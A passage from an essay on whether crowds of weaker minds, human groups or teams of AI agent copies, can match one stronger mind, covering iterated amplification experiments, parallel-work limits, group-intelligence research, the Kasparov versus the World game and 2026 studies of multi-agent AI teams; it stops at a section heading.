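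Christiano first wanted a precise way to describe what a person would conclude after much better reflection, and later a way to train AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed "iterated amplification" for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Whether it can work depends on how many hard problems can be divided into easier ones.

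### What happened when people judged the pieces

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the idea with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

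Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 55%. Adding one layer of quotations raised accuracy to 65%, and adding a second layer, of smaller claims, raised it to 69%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results and chose them separately for each case. Under two other rules that Ought reports, accuracy with both layers was 59% and 55%. The difference between one layer and two is also too small to show that the second layer helped.

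When the group accepted a false claim, it was nearly always because the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other remarks in the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation made this plain. The group also rejected true claims when the evidence lay in the tone of a whole passage. In one paragraph the reviewer clearly approved of a film, although hardly any single sentence said much about the film's quality.

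Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to fix much of this, and a two-layer experiment cannot rule that out. But people who saw an Ebert review in pieces often could not settle these claims, even though a review is only about a page long and anyone could settle most of them by reading the whole thing in a few minutes.

Deeper trees also have more steps that can fail. The research group EleutherAI tried the method on nested arithmetic with language models of GPT-3's generation. Mistakes increased as the nesting got deeper, partly because the models lost track of brackets, and one wrong step made the final answer wrong. Current models are far more reliable at arithmetic, and a verifier at each step would catch most such mistakes. It is much harder to check whether quotations from a film critic preserve the critic's irony.

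### What a division can miss

The library example has the same kind of fault. None of the seven copies asked what sort of books the library holds. If 20,000 of the 50,000 are picture books with 500 words each, the total is about 2.41 billion words instead of 4 billion, and there are more seconds than words. Every copy answered its own question sensibly. The copy estimating the length of a typical book might have thought of picture books if it had known that the question was about a town library. Adding more copies below it would have improved its estimate of a typical book's length, but the problem needed the average length of the books in this library.

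Some insights also require one mind to consider several facts at once. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing that six particular facts, out of a thousand that might be relevant, fit together. If each worker can consider ten facts at once, and the team deals the facts out at random, it takes about 6.5 trillion workers on average before one holds all six. A better mind that can consider a hundred facts at once needs about 1.1 million random draws on average. If the discovery needs only three facts, the numbers fall to about 1.4 million workers or 1,000 draws.

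| Facts needed | Tries, holding 10 facts at once | Tries, holding 100 facts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 million | 1,000 |
| 6 | 6.5 trillion | 1.1 million |

Random dealing is the worst case. If two of the six facts already look promising together, one worker can pass the pair to the next, which shortens the search greatly. Much of science seems to work like this. The large numbers apply to discoveries in which nothing looks promising until all the facts are together, and nobody knows how common those discoveries are.

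Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano in an exchange published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagined copies of a bright person who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and work for only one day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A copy could pass on its notes, but the next copy would have only a day to learn the calculus it needed to use them. Yudkowsky could not see how such a team would succeed except by running a program that none of its members understood.

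Christiano conceded that his scheme can do no better than one person thinking for as long as they like, but he expected that to be enough for the questions people face. He said the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks. Yudkowsky's example depends heavily on the one-day limit. People who live for decades can learn calculus, and Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies. The example shows that each member needs enough time or memory to master the longest idea that can't be divided, but not how long that idea is for any actual problem.

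The team might instead follow a program for a better mind. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a clerk who knows no Chinese answers letters in Chinese by following a rule book. A hall full of clerks could in principle run Einstein's brain the same way. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁵ simple operations a second is a common middle figure. If ten billion clerks each did one operation a second and lost no time passing slips of paper, they would take about 28 hours to run one second of Einstein's thinking, and about 100,000 years to run a year of it. They would also need the program, and to write it they would have to design a better mind.

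### The price of working together

Even when a problem divides well, the parts that don't divide limit how much time a team can save. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967. Let *p* be the share of a job that workers can do at the same time. The rest, 1 − *p*, consists of serial steps, which cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. If one worker needs one day for the whole job, *s* workers need (1 − *p*) days for the serial part and *p*/*s* days for the rest. They are faster than one worker by a factor of

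1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If 95% of the job can run in parallel, no team can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one worker.

| Share in parallel | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | No limit on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

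Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but in 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand workers spend 5% of their time on serial steps and 95% on parallel work, they do about 950 times as much as one worker could in that time. The law is therefore a much milder limit for a team that wants to check a thousand proofs than for a team that wants one proof by Friday.

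Talking also takes time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, noted in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a team of *n* has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them. Ten people have 45 links, a hundred have 4,950, and a thousand have 499,500. Suppose each member works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time talking with each colleague. A team of 40 would have 820 hours a week left for other work, about as much as 20 people who never had to talk, and a team of 81 would have none.

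Large organisations avoid linking everyone to everyone else by having people report to a manager, which needs only about one link per person. If every manager has ten subordinates, six layers of management are enough for a million workers. But each manager passes up only a summary, and has to decide what to include without knowing everything that people elsewhere have found. A manager may therefore leave out a fact that seems irrelevant in one department but that another department needs.

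Some problems seem to consist almost entirely of steps that must be done in order. One example is to start with 3, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeat the process on each result. This gives 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on. A second worker can't begin the fourth squaring until somebody has finished the third, so a million workers would be no faster than one. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this type with about 80 trillion squarings and a number of more than 600 digits in place of 77. He expected it to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running one processor core for about three and a half years.

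In the small example, though, anyone who notices that the results repeat every four steps can say at once that the millionth is 25. Someone who knew the prime factors of Rivest's number could have taken a similar shortcut. A better mind may see that it can skip a series of steps that a crowd could only work through in order.

Long addition shows that a crowd, too, can sometimes avoid a chain of steps that seem to need doing in order. Each column may need a carry from the column to its right, but a team can give each member a block of columns to add twice, once with a carry coming in and once without. Once the carries are known, everyone keeps the right answer. Computer scientists have identified a large class of problems, called P-complete, that they believe no such trick can speed up very much. If a trick could greatly speed up one of them, every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently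 could be sped up greatly too. This is strong circumstantial evidence for their belief, but nobody has proved it, and how much of a job seems serial often depends on the best method known so far.

### A brain is also a crowd

These objections seem to prove too much, because they would also rule out intelligent brains. A brain consists of about 86 billion neurons, none of which understands anything or fires more than a few hundred times a second. Yet Einstein worked out general relativity with a brain made of them. If neurons can make up a mind like his, it would be odd if physicists, who are far cleverer than neurons, could not. The commenter on AISafety.info made much the same point, and thought that enough organisation could make many minds behave like one greater mind.

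A group of people differs from a single brain in how much information its parts can exchange. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured speech in 17 languages and found that each conveys about 39 bits of information a second. The two halves of a brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries only one bit a second, which is a cautious guess, the halves exchange about five million times as much information as two people in conversation. When surgeons cut the bundle to treat severe epilepsy, the halves begin to act partly like separate minds. Many of these patients cannot name an object shown only to the right half of the brain, although they can pick it out from a group with their left hand.

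Raw traffic exaggerates the difference, since much of it is probably redundant. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that all of a person's behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, conveys only about 10 bits a second. Even so, two parts of one brain can share a half-formed idea without putting it into sentences, as a physicist must do before a colleague can use it.

Copies of an AI model could exchange information faster than people can, but at present they mostly exchange text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, each piece carries at most 17 bits. The model's internal state while it produces that piece might be 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. Copies could in principle share far more by passing these numbers directly, although how much of the extra information would be useful is an open question.

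The other difference is organisation. Evolution and learning have adjusted the connections in a brain, and training adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network. For each connection, the training procedure calculates how a small change would affect the final error, then adjusts the connection to reduce that error. No company can do this with its staff. When a product fails, nobody can calculate how much a particular memo contributed, so the company learns slowly and often learns the wrong thing, even when everyone on the staff is honest and wants the same result.

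The brain shows that weak parts can add up to a strong mind, but it gives much less reason to expect the same from a crowd of people sending each other messages. If engineers linked a million copies of a model as closely as the parts of a brain and trained the links, the result might well match a much better mind. But the engineers would then have combined the copies into a new mind, which is different from adding more workers.

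### Agent teams as distributed systems

Engineers have worked for decades on the related problem of getting many computers with separate memories to cooperate by sending messages. They call such an arrangement a distributed system. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that teams of AI agents are distributed systems too and should run into the same limits. They gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs of twenty small tasks each, and varied how many tasks depended on earlier ones.

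Amdahl's law gave a good estimate of the most a team could gain. When about 90% of the work could run in parallel, the typical speed-up was 2.19 times, and the law allows five agents at most 3.6. On highly serial jobs, teams used 5.83 times as much text as one agent, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast. In all these jobs, the teams followed a coordinator's fixed plan. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, they edited the same files at once, overwrote one another's code and started tasks before the parts they needed existed. The median speed-up dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. The one advantage of self-organising teams was that quick agents could take over work from slow ones.

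Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how fast teams finish jobs with a known division into parts. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) examines whether a team can reach a good solution at all when the parts affect one another. In its model, each agent is responsible for one part of a shared solution and looks for improvements while the other parts stay fixed. Each agent also receives a "correction", information about how its changes would affect the others' parts. A verifier scores every proposal, and a coordinator merges those that don't interfere with one another.

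Ilin and Richtárik prove that, under certain conditions, such a team closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the best solution in each round, on average, until errors in the corrections stop further progress. If the corrections are exact, the team can get arbitrarily close to the best solution. They tested this on planning routes for robots that must not collide. Three agents with corrections found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Without corrections, the same team rarely avoided collisions. So dividing a problem can improve the answer as well as the speed, at least for a model that struggles with the whole problem at once.

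A key condition of the proof is that whenever the solution is not yet the best possible, at least one agent can improve it by changing only its own part. Ilin and Richtárik call a failure of this condition a "single-block trap", and their example is two software modules that share an interface. Suppose the program's loss, which the agents are trying to minimize, is 1 with the old interface, 0 with the new one, and 5 if only one module has changed. Neither agent will change its module first, because that would raise the loss from 1 to 5. Adding a thousand agents to each module wouldn't help, because they would all reject the same change.

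One agent in charge of both modules would escape this trap easily. A team could also accept a temporary loss, as companies do when they replace old software, but someone has to foresee that the loss will be worth it. Both remedies get harder as more modules have to change together. With twenty modules and three possible designs for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and the agent in charge must either search them or understand the program well enough to know which to try.

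## Human groups compared with their best members

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for more than a century. The results depend on the task and on whether the group is compared with its average member, its best member, or someone much more able than anyone in it.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, asked people to crack a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, a person or group proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. A good sum can reveal several letters at once. For example, the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so adding all ten letters gives a two-letter answer, and those letters must stand for 4 and 5. Groups of three, four and five proposed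 more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, and a fourth or fifth member made no detectable difference. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on similar puzzles.

A group can outdo its best member, but the best of three ordinary people is not very exceptional. If ability follows a normal curve, the best of three people picked at random is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. On these puzzles, a member who sees a good move can also easily show the others why it is good. Groups did less well when they had to work out a hidden rule from examples. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four matched the best of four individuals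 at rejecting implausible rules, but matched only the second-best at finding the correct one.

Groups also waste some of their members' effort. In Ringelmann's experiments, men pulling on a rope alone averaged about 85 kilograms of force, but in groups of fourteen they averaged only about 61 each. In 1979, Bibb Latané and colleagues asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Groups of six produced about 40% of their members' combined sound when shouting alone. Some of the loss came from poor coordination. But students also made less noise when they shouted alone while believing that five others were shouting with them, so part of the loss came from reduced effort.

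Brainstorming has a similar problem. Donald Taylor and colleagues found at Yale in 1958 that four people working separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four people working together. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, had claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of the loss to people having to take turns to speak. People who worked alone but had to wait for a signal before speaking also came up with far fewer ideas. Copies of a program don't slack off in groups or have to take turns to speak, so we can learn little from these losses about how well software can work in teams.

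### Measuring a group's intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern in a general factor, *g*, which IQ tests estimate. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar pattern in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which Woolley and colleagues named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Success at checkers had a correlation of 0.52 with *c*, but only 0.18 with the members' average IQ and 0.13 with the highest IQ in the group. The two IQ correlations were not distinguishable from chance.

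The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was an architectural design problem. IQ predicted how well individuals did when they worked on this problem alone (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average IQ did not reliably predict how well the group did. Across both studies, groups had a higher *c* when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

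The data are too limited to show that members' ability hardly matters and that adding a much better mind to a team would therefore be a poor way to improve it. With only 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. The groups were also probably similar in average ability. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9.

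Bates and Gupta (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women in a group had the effect that Woolley and colleagues had reported.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the available studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task across 857 groups. The correlation for members' average IQ was 0.06, though only 366 groups had the necessary data. This seems to favour Woolley's view, but most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the *c* factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Three earlier meta-analyses, which drew on a much wider range of research,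 had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.26 for *c*.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, defended *c* with data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups. How a group worked together best predicted its *c*, and was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies were the researchers' own. Rowe's team tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors described the results better than one. Individual and collective intelligence predicted marks for group assignments about equally well.

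A group's performance probably depends on both its members' ability and how they work together, but nobody has measured well how much each matters. None of these experiments compared a group with one person of far higher ability.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. It lasted four months, with about a day for each side's move. Four players aged 14 to 19 acted as coaches. On each turn they each recommended a move, and the voters' side played the move with the most votes.

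Marko and Haworth (1999) report in *The Kasparov-World Match* that an estimated three million people visited the site and about 5,000 voted. At least 90% of the voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others gathered at a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged, and volunteers ran chess programs to check their ideas.

One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the bulletin board's findings in a growing tree of possible continuations and published detailed arguments for her recommendations to the voters. On the tenth move, the World played a new queen move that she had found. From then until move 50, her recommendation won every vote, even when the other three coaches agreed on a different move. On move 26 it won by 42.61% to 42.14%. Krush writes in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that Kasparov seemed to think "Irina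 Krush" was a pseudonym for a secret army of grandmasters, and that in some respects it was a pseudonym for the bulletin board.

Later computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with perfect play. The voters then rejected Krush's advice on the next two moves. Marko and Haworth thought the second was probably the crucial mistake, but more complete analysis has since shown that the World could still have drawn. The losing move came on move 54, when the voters followed Krush. Each of the other three coaches had recommended a move that would have kept the draw. The voters had good moves to choose from but no verifier to identify them, and the adviser they had learned to trust was wrong. Few people could have done better, since even Kasparov failed to find the winning line when he analysed the position straight after the game.

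Krush's recommendation for move 58 arrived late because of an email problem, and the voters chose a weaker move. Many of them blamed this for the defeat, although the game was already lost. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

The World clearly played far better than its average voter could have, and probably better than any of its coaches would have alone. But the thousands of voters contributed little compared with a few dozen people, including grandmasters such as Alexander Khalifman, who won an official world championship while the game was in progress. Kasparov also had help. He sometimes consulted two other grandmasters, and he read the World's bulletin board during the game. One game between two teams can't show how many ordinary players it takes to match a champion, but it suggests that organisation mattered more than the number of voters. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov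 had easily beaten an online crowd that had much less help.

Later crowds have had mixed results. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The next year, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, only drew with 143,000. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) notes that mentors advised the crowd. Free chess programs are far stronger than any person, so even a few voters who consulted one could have affected the result.

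### Researchers and breakthroughs

Science provides a longer record of what happens when more people work on hard problems. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of progress with the number of researchers in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

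Those extra researchers did keep chips improving at a steady exponential rate, which supports the case for numbers. But each doubling took much more labour than the last, perhaps because the remaining problems were harder or because additional researchers duplicated one another's work and so contributed less. We can't tell these explanations apart from the totals, which matters a good deal for forecasts of AI progress that rely on the same data. The totals also don't show how fast chips would have improved if the industry had hired a few much better researchers instead.

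Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in 2019. They measured how far each work "disrupted" its field by checking whether later works that cited it also cited the older works it built on. If later works cited only the new work, it had apparently replaced its predecessors. As teams grew from one person to fifty, papers fell by about 70 percentile points on this measure. Large teams mostly developed existing ideas. For example, Einstein predicted gravitational waves in a solo paper in 1916, and the 2016 paper announcing their detection had about a thousand authors.

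This doesn't show that breaking up large teams would produce more breakthroughs, because scientists choose the size of a team to suit the problem, and nobody could have built the gravitational-wave detectors alone. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have also objected that papers with longer reference lists tend to score lower on this measure of disruption, whatever their originality. Teams do better on other measures, such as citations. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi found in 2007 that a team's paper in science or engineering was about six times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

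Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed 4,710 people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point scored, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later in life. At those rates, an extra 12 points, roughly the gap between a bronze and a gold medal in some years, goes with about 36% more papers and 70% more citations. Everyone in the sample was already very good at mathematics, so ability seems to keep mattering well beyond the level of a competent professional. Opportunity also mattered, since competitors from poor countries later published about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich ones.

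The deaths of leading scientists are closer to an experiment, because the timing of an early death is mostly chance. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 star life scientists who died while still active, and found that their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. In a later study of 452 such deaths, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A field can therefore replace a star, at least in the life sciences, and some stars may have kept newcomers out. But the newcomers were presumably able too, so the finding is weak evidence that numbers can replace ability.

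### Culture as a collective achievement

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the planet less through individual brilliance than by learning from one another and passing on more in each generation than anyone could invent alone. One of his examples is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries, because they lacked the Inuit's inherited knowledge of how to hunt, dress and travel there and could not work it out in time.

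In 2004 Henrich had published a simple model of how such knowledge accumulates. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person of the last one. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better than the original. Under his assumptions about how the copies vary, the change in skill per generation is

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

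If β is 1 and α is 5, fifty people lose about half a unit of skill per generation, because even their best copy is usually worse than the original. A thousand people gain about 2.5 units and a million gain about 9.4. The million therefore progress less than four times as fast as the thousand, which is the familiar diminishing return to extra attempts. But the gains add up, because each generation starts from the last one's best result. After a hundred generations, the thousand are about 250 units ahead of where they began. The model assumes a verifier, since people can tell who is most skilled, and it assumes that improvements never get harder to find.

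Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians after rising seas cut them off more than ten thousand years ago. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support a link between population size and technology. The laboratory evidence for the link is stronger. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2 to 16. The larger groups improved their tools more often and better preserved the skill of making the more complicated ones.

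Evans and colleagues extend this kind of argument to the evolution of primates. They say primates' intelligence grew with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

Individual minds also have to be good enough for culture to accumulate. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. This supports Henrich's view that social learning sets people apart. But this gap in social learning is also a difference between individual minds, and no number of chimpanzees has made up for it. Chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions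 of years, and their tools are still mostly simple, such as sticks and stones.

The strongest evidence that progress doesn't depend on particular geniuses comes from discoveries that several people made independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922, including calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz invented. If Newton had died young, the world would still have had calculus. But Leibniz was also an exceptional mathematician, and the list doesn't show that a large enough group of ordinary mathematicians would have invented it.

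## Teams of AI agents compared with stronger single models

AI systems allow a cleaner test than human groups do. A researcher can run ten or a hundred exact copies of one model on a problem, then give the same problem to a better model and see which does better. A fair test should also include copies that work separately, because a team of ten could do better than one copy just by making ten attempts. Few studies make both comparisons, and in the most famous case OpenAI tested only the team.

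### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or can speed up without bound in a finite time. On 5 September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

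According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

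One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model as soon as one was ready. The groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and worked from such prompts. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

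Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents must have spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on talking. At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need about 82 years to write as much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes Navier–Stokes' share about $6.5 million.

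Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, thought the success came mainly from the very powerful model OpenAI had trained. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried it because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

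Brown's opinion carries some weight, since teamwork between agents is his field. But if the proof needed both a powerful model and a large team, it is hard to say how much each contributed. An older model might have failed with any number of agents, and the new one might have failed with a single agent. The Euler result shows that 100 agents were enough for one famous problem, but the Navier–Stokes agents had that solution to build on, as well as a newer model and new prompts. OpenAI changed all of these along with the number of agents, so we can't tell from the run what the extra agents added.

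### How best to use a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not. It tested Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model with 27 billion parameters, on 12 long tasks. These included writing fast programs for graphics chips, filling gaps in a formal mathematical proof, and using well samples to find the source of groundwater pollution. Agents usually had 12 hours, and a verifier scored their work. Agents on a team could post and read notes on a shared forum, and none had an assigned role.

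Wang and colleagues compared the best of 100 agents working alone with the best of ten teams of ten. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. The table shows five of them. Each task has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Task | One agent, average | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
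| Source of pollution | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graphics-chip program (KDA) | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Graphics-chip program (Kimi-Linear) | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The best score grows slowly with the number of attempts, which explains most of this. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of ten attempts is only 0.97 standard deviations below the expected best of a hundred. On the network task, teams scored 2.3 standard deviations higher on average than lone agents, so ten team attempts had a higher expected best score than a hundred individual attempts.

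One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it needs a very high average score to compete. Wang and colleagues tested teams of this size on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat them by 8 to 30%. A team of 100 also did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and on two it did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. Ten teams of ten was the best arrangement on three of the tasks. On the fourth, the network task, two teams of 50 did best, and both got the maximum score.

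The evidence for the fall from 64 to 100 agents is fairly weak, because Wang and colleagues ran each size only once or twice per task. At both sizes, the forum's index also listed only unread posts and the newest 100, whereas smaller teams could see everything. A better forum might move the peak. The forum posts suggest that large teams also disappoint because agents copy one another. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, six agents resubmitted another agent's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good answer quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one.

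On three tasks, teams in which a manager assigned all the work scored below both leaderless teams and agents working separately, at every budget. The workers could not talk to one another and often had to wait for the manager. In leaderless teams, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In one of those five, the leading agent told another agent to hold back. That agent spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting, and the team came fourth out of ten.

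### A game that only teams finished

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a team succeeding where separate copies failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, both alone and in teams of three or five that shared a log. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules, the goal and the controls.

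Teams of five agents finished 8.0% of their games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three. Most of the gain came from a few games. In a game called LP85, none of 64 agents working alone finished, while 13 of 20 teams of five did.

The team's 65% success rate on LP85 is too high to be explained by five agents each trying separately. Lone agents failed all 64 attempts, so the highest plausible success rate for one agent is about 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. But the result doesn't show that a lone agent could never finish. If its chance were one in a thousand, about 1,050 separate attempts would give the same 65% chance of at least one success.

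Giving one agent more moves did not replace the team either. A lone agent with five times the usual number of moves never succeeded more than 10% of the time on any level of LP85. But when Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual moves among five, the team made no progress after the first level and did worse than the lone agent. Each member needs enough resources to discover something it can share.

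A second task, writing a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, shows how sharing helps. In the best three-hour run by a team of three, the first agent noticed that its method left gaps and suggested placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible. Its own version was too slow to be very useful. The second agent read the suggestion and wrote a faster version from scratch that tried every orientation of each piece. The third agent also counted contact with the sides of the rectangle. The team's program filled about 94.5% of the rectangle on average, while the best program from 60 lone agents filled 88.3%. The strongest lone agent had also tried maximising contact, but never got it to work as well.

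Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked in a similar way on writing the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours the team had a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human effort. One agent had fallen behind with a design that could no longer win on its own, but it took the lead by combining part of that design with another agent's.

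### When one agent does as well

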